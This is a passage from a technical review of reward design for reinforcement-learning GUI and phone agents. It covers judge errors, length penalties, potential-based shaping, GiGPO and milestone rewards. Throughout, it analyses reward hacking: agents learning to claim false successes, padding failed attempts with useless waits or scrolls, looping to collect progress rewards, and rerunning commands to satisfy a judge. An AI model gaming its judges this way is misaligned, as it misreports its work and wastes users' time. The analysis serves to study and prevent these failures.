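MobileRL's replay could repeat a judge's mistake, because it selects attempts by their advantage. In the group above, a plain outcome reward would make the real and false successes equally likely to be stored in the buffer. With SPA at $\alpha = 1$, the false success has an advantage of +2.54 and would probably be stored, while the real ones, at or below +0.01, would probably not. Training would then replay the false success without the real ones that could have counteracted it.

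The settings allow replayed attempts to fill a mini-batch, but Xu and colleagues expect to sample each stored attempt only about once on average, which limits how often one false success can be reused in training. They don't describe checking an attempt again before replaying it. Such a check would take little compute compared with running a phone emulator, and it would help most if it used a different judge, since the same judge may repeat its error.

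MobileRL's failure filtering samples a task less often, and eventually removes it, if all attempts at it fail for two epochs in a row. A false success resets this count and keeps an impossible task in training. As the only positive example in its group of 16, the false success also gets an advantage of +3.87. SPA doesn't affect this advantage, because a lone success earns the full reward at any length.

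### How far judged success can outrun real success

Judges can become less reliable during training, as agents learn what they accept. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeekJudge*, measured this with desktop agents on three groups of OSWorld tasks: the Chrome browser, the presentation program Impress, and the operating system. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 75 updates, using one of three judges as the reward. For every training attempt they also recorded the verdict of OSWorld's own rules, which the agent was not trained on. The table shows how the two success rates changed, in percentage points averaged over the three groups:

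| Judge | Rise in judged success | Rise in rule-based success | Rise the rules don't confirm | Judged minus rule-based at start | Judged minus rule-based at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 | 4.2 | +8.2 | +12.4 |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | 25.0 | −7.4 | +17.7 |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | 2.9 | −16.9 | −13.9 |

The rules did not confirm five-sixths of the apparent progress with CUAJudge. Before training, CUAJudge accepted fewer attempts than the rules did, so it would have looked strict in a comparison of acceptance rates. By the end of training, it accepted far more than the rules did. OS-Themis stayed stricter than the rules throughout.

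The agents trained with CUAJudge also did worse on new tasks. Scored by the rules, they completed 25.1 per cent of the test tasks, against 30.2 per cent for agents trained on the rules themselves and 31.6 per cent for those trained with SeekJudge. Agents trained with OS-Themis, a strict judge, reached only 25.6 per cent, so strictness alone didn't help. With a second base model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, training with CUAJudge gave slightly better test results than training on the rules (24.5 against 22.9 per cent), so a weak judge doesn't always harm training.

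Some of the unconfirmed rise may be real, because the rules also make mistakes. On a separate benchmark, Wan and colleagues had a person re-examine 71 attempts on which a strong judge and the rules disagreed, without knowing which of them had given which verdict. The person agreed with the judge in 48 cases. An agent could therefore learn valid solutions that the rules reject. But mistakes in the rules can hardly explain why the gap grew by 25 points with one judge and by 3 to 4 points with the others on the same tasks.

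CUAJudge processes many screenshots of an attempt at once, while SeekJudge first writes a text timeline of the attempt, then selects individual screenshots to examine with specific questions. To test whether extra screenshots affect judgement, Wan and colleagues gave CUAJudge, running on a small model, the one screenshot that showed whether each attempt had succeeded, then added others from the same attempt. Its precision, the share of accepted attempts that were really successful, fell from 56 to 45 per cent, though it missed slightly fewer real successes. Adding meaningless images of the same size did not have this effect.

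This result matters for SPA because it suggests that some judges are easier to fool with long attempts than with short ones. MobileRL's judge also receives all the screenshots in a single image. Wan and colleagues used no explicit length reward and don't report how long the false successes were. Their measurements show that agents can learn to satisfy a GUI judge without doing the task, as the worked example above requires, but not that they do so by stopping early.

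An experiment with language models suggests that training can find very short false successes. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on imperfect verifiers, describes the experiment, in which a judge scored answers to mathematics problems. Training collapsed in 5 of 10 runs, and 88 per cent of the false successes were empty outputs. An empty answer is the closest textual equivalent of issuing Finish at once. *Checking the Checkers* adds that a model can exploit a systematic error only if it can reach whatever triggers that error. Finish is available at every step of every task, so a GUI agent that explores at all will sometimes try finishing early. If the judge accepts this even occasionally, training can reinforce it.

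Researchers disagree about how much training increases a model's exploitation of such errors. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes one view in which training is robust to mistaken acceptances, and a model that exploits them already did so before training. In the other view, training increases the exploitation. The paper tests this with 64 prompts. The verifier accepts exactly one wrong answer for each prompt, and the paper varies how many prompts share the same wrong answer. Even with the rate of mistakes fixed, sharing can either suppress or amplify reward hacking, so a judge's overall accuracy is not enough to predict the damage. Many GUI tasks could share an error of this kind if the judge accepts unsupported claims of completion.

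A robotics experiment shows the same problem with a judge that reads images. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a vision-language model judged a robot arm's attempts at a nut-assembly task and often signalled success before the task was complete. The agent trained on these signals collected more and more reward without ever completing the task. This happened without an efficiency reward, which would have given the agent another reason to stop at the early signal.

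### Judges that inspect the device

A judge can be more reliable if it looks beyond the agent's screenshots. *ProRe* (2025) argues that judges that only read a recording of the attempt perform poorly, partly because it shows only some of the device's state. If the agent never opened the saved event, no screenshot shows its date. ProRe therefore sends a second agent to find the missing evidence, for instance by opening the event. The agent under training then no longer has to check the date itself for the judge to see whether it is right. Hu and colleagues note in their survey that many GUI tasks leave objective evidence, such as form states and database changes.

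Probing takes time, so the judge also has to trade speed against care. *VeriCUA* (2026) trains a judge to decide when to probe. Skipping the probe raises both the reward for a correct verdict and the penalty for a wrong one. For example, suppose a correct verdict earns 1 without probing and 0.8 with it, a wrong verdict earns −1.5 without probing and −1 with it, and probing leads to the right verdict 95 per cent of the time. Probing then earns 0.71 on average, so the judge should skip it only when its verdict is at least 88 per cent likely to be right without it. If wrong verdicts earned 0 in both cases, as failures do under SPA, that threshold would fall to 76 per cent.

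## Acting too much: padding and loops that earn reward

To discourage agents from giving up early, a designer can penalize short failures more than long ones. But an agent can then reduce the penalty by padding a failed attempt with actions that do nothing for the task. If the designer rewards progress during the attempt, the agent may also be able to earn more reward by undoing progress and making it again.

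### MobileGUI-RL's penalty for early failure

In MobileGUI-RL, Shi and colleagues give a failed attempt of $T$ steps the reward

$$R_{\text{fail}}=-b\left(1-\frac{T}{T_{\max}}\right)$$

Here $b$ is the largest penalty and $T_{\max}$ is the step limit. With a limit of 25 steps, failing at step 5 costs $0.8b$ and failing at step 25 costs nothing. Each additional step in a failed attempt therefore raises the reward by $b/25$, whatever the step does. (The main text gives a limit of 25 steps but the appendix gives 15. With 15, each additional step is worth $b/15$.)

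Padding takes no skill because the agent can add a step by waiting, for as many seconds as it chooses, or by swiping down and then back up.

The penalty also discourages honest reports of failure. MobileGUI-RL's agent ends a task by declaring success or failure. Suppose a user asks it to move an event that isn't in the calendar. If the agent finds nothing and declares failure at step 5, it gets $-0.8b$. If it scrolls through empty weeks until step 25, it gets 0, although the user has waited longer for the same result.

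Shi and colleagues intended the penalty to make agents explore more before they stop. Useful exploration still earns more than padding, because it can turn a failure into a success. Padding is a risk when the agent has nothing useful left to try, or hasn't learned what would be useful.

### When padding pays

Suppose the agent has done all its work after $T$ steps and the result is correct with probability $p$. It can end the attempt now, or wait for one step first. A success earns $f(T)$, MobileGUI-RL's clipped discount for long successes. Waiting changes the average reward by

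$$\Delta=(1-p)\,\frac{b}{T_{\max}}-p\,\bigl[f(T)-f(T+1)\bigr]$$

The first term is what the agent gains if the attempt has failed, and the second is what it loses if the attempt has succeeded. One step of padding pays when

$$p<\frac{b/T_{\max}}{b/T_{\max}+f(T)-f(T+1)}$$

As a worked example with assumed values, take $b=0.5$, a discount rate of $\lambda=0.05$ and a limit of 25 steps. The table shows the success probability below which padding raises the average reward:

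| Steps before padding | One extra step, no clipping | Padding to step 25, no clipping | Padding to step 25, successes earn at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 34% | 45% | 59% |
| 10 | 40% | 48% | 74% |
| 15 | 46% | 52% | 100% |
| 20 | 53% | 55% | 100% |

Without clipping, padding to the step limit can raise expected reward even when the success rate is too high for a single extra step to do so. Each further step adds the same amount to the reward for a failure but subtracts less and less from the reward for a success, because the exponential discount flattens out. The agent therefore maximizes its expected reward either by stopping at once or by continuing to the limit.

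Clipping reduces the penalty for padding. In this example, every success from step 14 on earns the minimum reward, so extra steps no longer lower it, and the agent gains from padding whenever it might otherwise fail. An upper limit has a similar effect on short attempts. If no success can earn more than 0.7, finishing in 5 steps earns the same as finishing in 7, so an unsure agent gains by taking the two extra steps.

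A smaller penalty makes padding less attractive. With $b=0.1$ and no clipping, padding from step 10 to step 25 raises the expected reward only if the agent's chance of success is below 16 per cent. For comparison, the trained 7B agent completed 30 per cent of AndroidWorld tasks. Its training tasks were probably easier, because Shi and colleagues had removed those that the agent could not solve in a text simulation.

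These calculations assume that padding doesn't change the verdict, but it might. MobileGUI-RL's judge receives only the last few screenshots of an attempt. If the agent ends by waiting on the home screen, those screenshots may not show the saved event, and the judge may reject a real success. Padding could also push evidence of a mistake out of those screenshots.

Han and Qian's WM-R1 creates a similar incentive because it also penalizes short failures more than long ones. For a task with a 5-step reference solution, a sixth step lowers the reward for a success by 0.05 and raises the reward for a failure that completed no sub-task by 0.03. The extra step therefore increases the expected reward when the probability of success is below 37.5 per cent. From step 9 on, the reward for a success no longer falls, so padding increases the expected reward whenever the attempt might have failed.

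### When every attempt in a group fails

If every attempt in a GRPO group fails, the rewards under MobileGUI-RL's formula differ only through length, and the advantage becomes

$$A_i=\frac{T_i-\bar T}{\sigma_T}$$

where $\bar T$ and $\sigma_T$ are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths in the group. The size of the penalty cancels out. If seven attempts stop after 5 steps and the eighth scrolls until step 25, the eighth gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38. Those are the same numbers that an outcome reward would produce for one real success among seven failures.

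Shi and colleagues write that they follow DAPO in filtering out groups in which every attempt fails, because the rewards, and therefore the advantages, are all zero. That is true of a 0-or-1 reward, but their own formula gives zero only to failures at the step limit. The filter's effect therefore depends on what the code checks. If it checks the judge's verdicts, it removes these groups. If it checks for identical rewards, it keeps any group whose attempts differ in length, and training then reinforces length alone. This would matter most late in training, when the curriculum moved to harder tasks and the share of tasks that no attempt solved rose.

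If an agent gives up on every attempt at a task, all the attempts fail, and a working filter discards the group. The penalty can therefore discourage giving up only on tasks that the agent sometimes completes.

Filtering also doesn't stop padding from earning reward in groups with a few successes. As a worked example, take one success in 10 steps, four failures after 5 steps and three failures after 25 steps, with the same $b$ and $\lambda$ as before and no clipping:

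| Reward | First attempt, 10 steps | Four failures, 5 steps | Three failures, 25 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only, first attempt succeeds | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| MobileGUI-RL, first attempt succeeds | +2.20 | −0.83 | +0.37 |
| MobileGUI-RL, first attempt fails, no filter | −0.33 | −0.87 | +1.27 |

In the second row, the 25-step failures get a positive advantage even though the group contains a real success. This happens whenever the group's mean reward is below zero, because a failure at the step limit earns zero. Training then makes the actions in those attempts more likely, including any useless scrolling.

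MobileGUI-RL's averaging adds to the effect. Its published loss divides by the total amount of text the model produced across the group of attempts, so a 25-step failure carries roughly five times the weight of a 5-step one. MobileRL's formula averages within each attempt first, which would give the two failures equal weight.

It is unknown whether any of this happened, because Shi and colleagues count neither steps nor useless actions, even in their appendix, and their ablation doesn't isolate the penalty for early failure. The success rate rose, so the agent did more than pad, but it could have completed more tasks and still have padded the ones it failed. To find out, a researcher could train with and without the penalty and count how many actions in failed attempts leave the screen unchanged.

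A designer can avoid the problem by giving every failure the same reward, as SPA does. Padding then has no effect on the reward for a failure and lowers the reward for a success. A less drastic option is a fixed penalty for stopping before some minimum length, like the one in the Laguna report on software agents. An agent might pad up to the minimum, but padding beyond that would not increase its reward.

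### Progress that an agent can repeat

Agents can also game process rewards by repeating actions that earn them. *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes the classic case, in which a simulated rider was trained to balance a bicycle and steer it to a goal. In the first experiments, the agent was rewarded for riding towards the goal but not penalized for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, collecting reward on the half of each lap that led towards the goal and losing nothing on the other half.

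Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) quote this result and give a simpler example. An agent moves along a row of positions towards a goal worth 100 points, and every move subtracts 1 point. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for each move towards the goal. A move forward then earns 2 points and a move back loses 1, so each pair earns 1 point. With no limit on moves, the agent earns more by going back and forth than by reaching the goal. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe the same problem with a soccer robot that earns a bonus for getting the ball, because it may earn more by touching the ball repeatedly than by scoring.

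In the calendar task, a designer might give a reward of 0.2 for opening the event form and another 0.2 for typing the title. The agent could open the form, type "Dentist", press Back to discard the draft, and start again. Each loop takes three steps and earns 0.4. MobileRL's limit of 50 steps allows 16 loops, which earn 6.4 in total, while completing the task directly earns 1.4, including the outcome reward.

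### Why potential-based rewards cancel around a loop

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards leave the best behaviour unchanged. The designer assigns each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which might express how close the state is to the goal. A move from state $s$ to state $s'$ then earns the extra reward

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

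Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, so a reward $t$ steps in the future counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as one now. When $\gamma=1$, the extra reward is the change in potential.

For the loop in the calendar app, let the potential be 0 on the calendar, 0.2 on the empty form and 0.4 on the form with a title:

| Move | Bonus for progress only | Potential-based reward, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar to empty form | +0.2 | 0.2 − 0 = +0.2 |
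| Empty form to form with title | +0.2 | 0.4 − 0.2 = +0.2 |
| Form with title back to calendar | 0 | 0 − 0.4 = −0.4 |
| Whole lap | +0.4 | 0 |

Discarding the draft now loses the agent as much reward as it gained by writing it. The gain and loss cancel for any choice of potential, because one trip around the loop adds and subtracts each screen's potential once.

With a discount, single laps need not sum to exactly zero. As *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, individual moves in a loop can still earn a positive reward. What the potential guarantees is that the extra rewards over the whole attempt add up to the same amount for every policy (a policy is a rule for choosing actions). *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the total for an attempt that starts in state $s_0$ and ends in state $s_T$:

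$$G'=G+\gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

where $G$ is the original discounted reward and $G'$ includes the extra rewards. Everything that happened between the start and the end drops out.

The theorem has conditions because the last state still matters. If attempts can go on forever, $\gamma$ must be below 1 and the potential must be bounded, so that the end term vanishes. If $\gamma=1$, every policy must eventually reach an end state from which it earns nothing more. A step limit ensures this for a GUI agent. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that the potential must be zero in all end states. Otherwise, an agent that types the title and issues Finish without saving would keep 0.4. With a zero potential at the end, issuing Finish subtracts the 0.4.

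A designer could also stop the loop by rewarding each milestone only once per attempt. But an agent that typed the title and then gave up would still keep its bonus as partial credit.

The discount factor in the extra reward must also match the one that training uses. Suppose a designer sets the potentials, which measure the work still to do, to −0.4, −0.2 and 0, and computes the extra rewards with $\gamma=0.9$. If the training code adds up the rewards without a discount, each lap through these three states earns 0.22 + 0.20 − 0.36 = 0.06. Sixteen laps earn 0.96, almost as much as completing the task.

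Ng and colleagues also proved that if an extra reward for moves between states does not have this form, it may make a worse policy optimal, unless one knows more about the environment. Some of these rewards still don't cause loops. For example, if an app doesn't let the agent undo a step, the agent can't collect a plain bonus for that step twice.

The theorem is of limited use for GRPO. All attempts in a group start from the same state, so potential-based rewards add the same constant to each attempt's total. GRPO then subtracts the group's mean, which removes the constant. If every step gets the advantage of the whole attempt, a correct potential-based reward therefore changes nothing. It can help only in a training method that gives different steps different credit.

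### Length rewards do not have this form

SPA and the other length formulas are meant to score shorter successes higher, so they can't be potential-based. Under an undiscounted outcome reward, the 5-step and 10-step calendar routes are equally good, and a potential-based reward would keep them equally good. At full strength, SPA halves the reward of the 10-step success, which no potential can do when both routes have the same start and the same potential at the end. SPA also depends on what happened in other attempts, so it isn't a reward for moves within a single attempt.

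Time-dependent potentials do not change this. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes an extension of the theorem to potentials of the form $\Phi(s,t)$, where $t$ is the step number. If a designer set $\Phi=-0.01t$ to subtract 0.01 from the reward at every step, the final step would add back the total subtracted, because the potential must return to zero at the end.

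MobileGUI-RL's discount for successes is closer to the theory. Without clipping, $e^{-0.05T}$ is about $0.951^T$, the value of a reward of 1 at step $T$ under an ordinary discount factor of 0.951. The discount is therefore part of the goal, making later success worth less, rather than an aid to learning.

A wait that leaves the device unchanged should earn no reward. It is a loop with only one screen, so an undiscounted potential-based reward for it is $\Phi(s)-\Phi(s)=0$. But in an attempt that fails, MobileGUI-RL's penalty for early failure gives the agent $b/25$ for the same wait. SPA never rewards waiting, though it risks teaching agents to skip steps they need.

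The same paper on reward shaping describes a method called PIES, which shrinks the extra rewards during training until they no longer affect which policy is best. A designer could try this with the early-failure penalty, keeping it while the agent still gives up too easily and then phasing it out. The agent would then have to unlearn any padding it had learned. Also, in groups where every attempt fails, dividing by the standard deviation would keep the penalty's effect at full strength until the penalty itself was almost exactly zero.

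### Rerunning commands to satisfy a judge

In *Lean4AgenticRL*, Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) observed reward-driven repetition directly. Their agents fix software bugs and carry out tasks by typing commands rather than operating a graphical interface. The agent first explores the problem and writes a plan. A language model divides the plan into stages, such as reproducing the bug and verifying the fix. For each stage, it uses Lean, a programming language for machine-checked proofs, to state what must be true at the end. Code checks some of these conditions, and a language model judges the rest. A stage earns +1 if its conditions hold and −1 if they don't.

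One condition may require the agent to try a fix repeatedly. The agent can satisfy the judge by running the same test several times without changing anything in between, which makes it look as if it has been working on the fix. Unlike the bicycle rider, which collects a reward on every lap, this agent is rewarded based on the judge's verdict on the whole stage.

Wang and colleagues responded with six rules that a program can check. The rules flag:

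- the third run in a row of the same command
- commands that do nothing, such as a pause
- commands that only print fixed text
- longer scripts that only print fixed text
- a step without any action, unless it is the last one
- a repeated command within a stage when the agent has changed nothing since

Breaking a rule can only lower the reward of a step, and obeying the rules earns nothing. Wang and colleagues chose this design so that the checks could not become another source of reward to exploit. The resulting rewards for a single step are:

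| Attempt | Stage | Ordinary step | Step that breaks a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Passed | 1.5 | −1 |
| Succeeds | Not passed | 0.5 | −1 |
| Fails | Passed | −0.8 | −1 |
| Fails | Not passed | −1.2 | −1.2 |

Stage rewards apply only when no attempt in the group succeeds or at least 75 per cent do. In other groups, every step gets the outcome reward instead.

Although the penalty only subtracts reward, it can still leave repeated commands above their group's average when every attempt in the group fails. If rerunning a test leads the judge to pass a stage, the repeated commands earn −1, compared with −1.2 if the stage hadn't passed. Suppose a stage contains 15 steps at −1.2 from honest attempts, plus 3 ordinary and 2 repeated steps from an attempt that the judge wrongly passed. The mean is −1.12, so the repeated steps get an advantage of about +0.8.

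The rules seem to have worked. Wang and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model for 30 updates with and without them, then tested it on SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues. The model resolved 44.0 per cent of the issues before training, 49.4 per cent after training without the rules, and 56.0 per cent after training with them. The model trained without the rules repeated commands 66.8 per cent more often than the untrained model and made 18.7 per cent more tool calls than the model trained with them. It also filled its context with printed text and placeholder commands.

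The comparison suggests that the judged reward caused the repetition, because the two trained agents differ only in the rules, and the untrained model repeated itself less. The effect on success is less certain. If the 500 issues are treated as independent, the 6.6-point difference is about two standard errors, and that leaves out variation between training runs. Wang and colleagues also report that the agent trained with the rules showed almost none of the behaviour the rules detect. Training penalized that behaviour, so this result doesn't show whether the agent found other ways to pad. The lower number of tool calls is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on the rules.

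A stronger model rechecked 5,912 stage rewards that the judge gave during training and disagreed with 4.8 per cent of them. But any agent can run a command twice, so it could learn to exploit even a small error rate.

### Repetition on a screen

Similar checks for GUI agents would need different rules, because Wang and colleagues did not use visual signals in training and repeated actions on a screen are often necessary. An agent may have to swipe several times to reach the end of a list, tap a plus sign four times to order four tickets, or wait repeatedly for a slow page. A rule against the third identical action would penalize all of these. Comparing screenshots and exempting actions that change the screen would allow the swipes and taps, but not the waits. It would also allow padding that changes the screen, such as opening a menu and closing it again. To catch that padding, the program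 would have to recognize that the agent had returned to an earlier state without making progress. Screenshots may not be enough to tell, because the screen can look the same after the agent has changed a setting.

There is little direct evidence that GUI training teaches agents to pad or loop for reward. Hu and colleagues warn in their survey that overly dense rewards provoke reward hacking, but this doesn't establish how often agents click, scroll or wait to earn reward. Benchmarks such as ComponentBench record loops in trained agents but can't show whether a reward caused them. An agent that scrolls for 20 steps because it can't find a button produces the same screenshots as one that scrolls because its training penalty favored long failures. A researcher could test for this by giving the same impossible task, with different step limits, to agents trained with and without the penalty. If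 the penalty taught padding, agents trained with it should continue to the limit more often, even after they have tried every option on the screen.

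## Scoring individual actions instead of total length

A length reward changes the score of a whole attempt, so the useful actions in a long but successful attempt lose credit along with the wasted ones. The alternative is to work out which actions helped and score each one separately. In the calendar detour, the stray swipe would get less credit than typing the title. Ideally, a check that could catch a mistake would also keep its credit.

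Failed attempts also contain actions that deserve credit. *STEP* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 100 failed attempts at OSWorld tasks with successful ones by hand. Of the failures, 78 per cent contained a sequence of steps that also occurred in a successful attempt, and about 39 per cent of the individual steps were valid. To avoid penalizing these steps, Chen and colleagues train only on successes. They acknowledge that successes can also contain ineffective actions, but their method gives every step of a success the same initial credit.

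### Comparing actions taken from the same screen

Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, score steps without a separate judge. Their method, GiGPO, keeps GRPO's advantage for the whole attempt and adds an advantage for each step:

1. The agent attempts the same task several times from the same starting point.
2. The training code finds states that occur more than once, either in different attempts or within one attempt. All the actions taken from the same state form a step group.
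3. Each action gets a discounted return, $R_t=\sum_{k=t}^{T}\gamma^{k-t}r_k$, where $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$ and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With a single outcome reward at the end, this is $\gamma^{T-t}$ for a success and 0 for a failure.
4. Applying GRPO's advantage formula to the returns within a step group gives the step advantage, $A^S$.
5. The total advantage is $A^E+\omega A^S$, where $A^E$ is the advantage of the whole attempt. Feng and colleagues set $\omega=1$.

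Their example comes from WebShop, a simulated shopping site. In one attempt, the agent opens the wrong product, returns to the search results, opens the right product and succeeds. In another, it goes to the next page of results and fails. The agent makes all three choices from the same results page. Opening the right product gets the highest step advantage, opening the wrong product gets a lower one because success came later, and going to the next page gets the lowest.

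The next table applies the method to the two calendar routes as a worked example, with $\gamma=0.95$. It shows the three screens from which the two attempts took different actions:

| Screen | Action | Route | Discounted return | Step advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week view | Tap the 3 pm slot | Shortest | 0.86 | +1.32 |
| Week view | Swipe to next week | Detour | 0.66 | −1.11 |
| Week view | Tap the 3 pm slot | Detour | 0.74 | −0.21 |
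| Form with title | Tap Save | Shortest | 0.95 | +1.09 |
| Form with title | Open the reminder settings | Detour | 0.81 | −1.33 |
| Form with title | Tap Save | Detour | 0.90 | +0.24 |
| Week view with the event | Finish | Shortest | 1.00 | +1.00 |
| Week view with the event | Open the event to check it | Detour | 0.95 | −1.00 |

The swipe and the visit to the reminder settings score lowest on their screens. The tap on the 3 pm slot in the detour attempt gets a slightly negative advantage because of the wasted steps that follow it, but the two taps together still score well above the swipe. Both attempts type the title from the same empty form, with advantages of +1 and −1, so the effects on that action cancel. Swiping back from next week gets zero because only one attempt visited that screen.

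Both attempts succeed, so their whole-attempt advantages are zero and the entire training signal comes from the step advantages. That signal depends on the discount, because with $\gamma=1$ every return in the table would be 1 and every step advantage would be zero. GiGPO therefore still favors finishing sooner, but it applies this preference separately at each screen.

### What happens to a useful check

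GiGPO penalizes the check of the saved event as well, because the date was right in both attempts.

If an agent finishes at once, it succeeds with probability $p$; if it checks first, it succeeds with probability $q$. Ignoring any steps needed to correct a mistake, checking has the higher average return when $0.95q>p$, so it must raise the success rate by about 5 per cent in relative terms. Under SPA at full strength, the same check on the 5-step task had to raise the success rate by 20 per cent.

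Dividing by the standard deviation weakens this protection. When both attempts succeed, it turns a difference of 0.05 in the returns into advantages of +1 and −1, just as it cancelled SPA's $\alpha$. Feng and colleagues also tested a version that only subtracts the mean, which would give the check an advantage of −0.025. With a 7-billion-parameter model, this version succeeded on 90.2 per cent of tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and 75.2 per cent in WebShop. The version with the division did about as well, at 90.8 and 72.8 per cent, while GRPO reached 77.6 and 66.1 per cent. A designer who wants to protect checks can therefore drop the division with little apparent loss in success rate, at least on these tasks.

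Feng and colleagues also tracked how often states recurred during training in ALFWorld. Early on, about 22 per cent of step groups contained ten or more visits to the same state. By iteration 75 the share had fallen to about 15 per cent, and by iteration 140 most groups contained six to eight visits, as would be expected if eight attempts followed a similar route without loops. The agent probably learned to repeat itself less, but without the same measurement for GRPO, it is unclear how much the step advantages contributed.

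### Screens that look alike

GiGPO needs states to match exactly. On a phone, a clock in the status bar or a new advertisement can make two otherwise identical screenshots differ. If no states match, every step advantage is zero and GiGPO reduces to GRPO. Feng and colleagues suggest matching similar states instead, but leave this for future work.

Looser matching would increase the risk of treating different states as the same. Suppose a third attempt switches the calendar to the wrong account, and the event form doesn't show which account is active. The agent taps Save and the attempt fails. Tapping Save on the completed form now has returns of 0.95, 0.90 and 0 across the three attempts, an average of 0.62. The detour's pointless visit to the reminder settings has a return of 0.81, so it appears better than saving.

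*Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared GiGPO's step advantages with advantages from steps that also shared the same history, and found notable errors of this kind. GRPO's whole-attempt advantages had even larger errors. The paper's method forms several groups for each step, each requiring more of the preceding states to match, and gives more weight to groups with longer shared histories. This would separate the third calendar attempt from the others if the account switch fell within the history it compares.

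Requiring matching histories leaves fewer actions to compare. *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, under this requirement, 33.7 per cent of steps in WebShop and 44.5 per cent in ALFWorld got no signal from the comparison. Real screens vary more than these simulations, so the share of steps without a signal could be higher for GUI agents.

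### GiGPO on phones

In *ClawGUI*, Tang, Lu and colleagues (2026) applied GiGPO to a 2-billion-parameter phone agent. They tested the agent on the 117 tasks in the Android benchmark MobileWorld that must be completed through the screen alone. Its success rate was 11.1 per cent before this training, 14.5 per cent after training with GRPO and 17.1 per cent with GiGPO.

The GRPO and GiGPO scores differ by three tasks. If each score comes from a single pass through the benchmark, its standard error is nearly 5 points, so the difference could easily be chance. The comparison also changes both the algorithm and the reward. The GRPO agent received only an outcome reward, while the GiGPO agent also received a score for every step from a second model, which used the screenshots before and after each action to judge whether the action had contributed to the task.

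Tang and colleagues motivate GiGPO with an example in which GRPO gives the same reward to two successful attempts, though one took 4 steps and the other 8. But they report only success rates, so the GiGPO agent may have completed more tasks while taking just as many redundant steps. Comparing the number of steps on tasks that both the GRPO and GiGPO agents completed would help show whether GiGPO reduced them.

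The added step scores could reverse GiGPO's preference for short routes. Suppose every approved action earns 0.1 and the second model approves all ten steps of the detour as plausible. At the week view, the swipe to next week would then have a discounted return of 1.40, against 1.23 for tapping the slot directly, because the longer route collects more step scores. A scorer that approves plausible actions can therefore reward padding even when the training method discounts later rewards.

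GiGPO can also reward a false success. If seven attempts tap the 3 pm slot and succeed in 5 steps, while an eighth issues Finish from the week view and the judge wrongly marks it as a success, that Finish has a return of 1 against 0.86 for the taps, which gives it a step advantage of +2.65. Tang and colleagues reduce this risk in emulators by inspecting the device as well as using a judge, but on physical phones they rely on the judge alone.

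Chen and colleagues also used a baseline they call GiGPO. With one model, it scored higher than GRPO on AndroidWorld (34.0 against 31.0 per cent) and OSWorld (21.1 against 18.9 per cent). With a stronger model, the OSWorld score fell from 29.5 per cent before training to 29.0 per cent after. But they describe the baseline as splitting attempts into steps and don't mention comparing actions from the same screen, so these results may not test the full method.

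### Milestones taken from successful attempts

Zheng, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents*, reward agents for reaching specific milestones on the way to the goal. They argue that process rewards often go to actions that can be executed but don't help complete the task. If the task is to add an event, for example, the agent can open the reminder settings and go back, but neither action brings it closer to finishing. Rewarding such actions can trap the agent in a poor strategy that keeps earning reward.

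The ADMIRE method creates milestones after an attempt succeeds. GPT-4o reads the action descriptions and screenshots and writes a short list of the essential steps, with placeholders for names, dates and similar details. When a later attempt succeeds, GPT-4o revises the list if the new route is clearly better, for example if the agent searched instead of scrolling a long way.

To match actions with milestones, a small language model converts the description of each action into a vector and compares it with the vector of the next milestone. A similarity $s$ above 0.75 counts as a hit, and the code moves on to the next milestone. If an attempt has reached $k$ of $K$ milestones, the milestone reward for a step is:

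| Attempt | Step that reaches a milestone | Any other step |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | $s$ | 0 |
| Fails | $k/K+0.5s$ | $k/K$ |

This reward is added to the outcome reward with a weight of 0.3, which falls by 1 per cent per training epoch. Training then compares each step with all the other steps in the group of attempts.

Zheng and colleagues compared ADMIRE with a plain outcome reward and with a process reward from GPT-4o, which judged whether each step was helpful. The success rates on AndroidWorld were:

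| Reward | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 18.1% | 32.8% |
| Outcome reward | 26.7% | 39.7% |
| Process reward | 27.5% | 36.2% |
| ADMIRE | 31.0% | 44.0% |

ADMIRE leads the outcome reward by about five of the 116 tasks with either model. Zheng and colleagues mark its results as statistically significant, but a gap that small could be chance if each score comes from a single test run. The process reward's weaker result with the 7B model also doesn't establish their argument about futile actions, because they instructed GPT-4o to reject irrelevant and idle steps and don't count how many such steps each agent took.

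The ablations support treating successes and failures differently. Adding $k/K$ to every step of a successful attempt lowered the success rate, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to diluted credit. Removing $k/K$ from failed attempts caused the largest drop, so partial credit for failures seems important. Updating the milestones had a less consistent effect. With the 7B model, ADMIRE scored higher than fixed milestones written by people on AndroidWorld (44.0 against 41.4 per cent), but lower on MobileMiniWoB++, a phone version of the small web tasks (61.1 against 63.0 per cent).

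### Reaching a milestone without making progress

Partial credit for failures is also the easiest part of ADMIRE to exploit, because every step of a failed attempt earns $k/K$, including redundant ones. If one attempt reaches three of four milestones and then waits ten times, while the others in its group fail without reaching any, the waits get a positive advantage.

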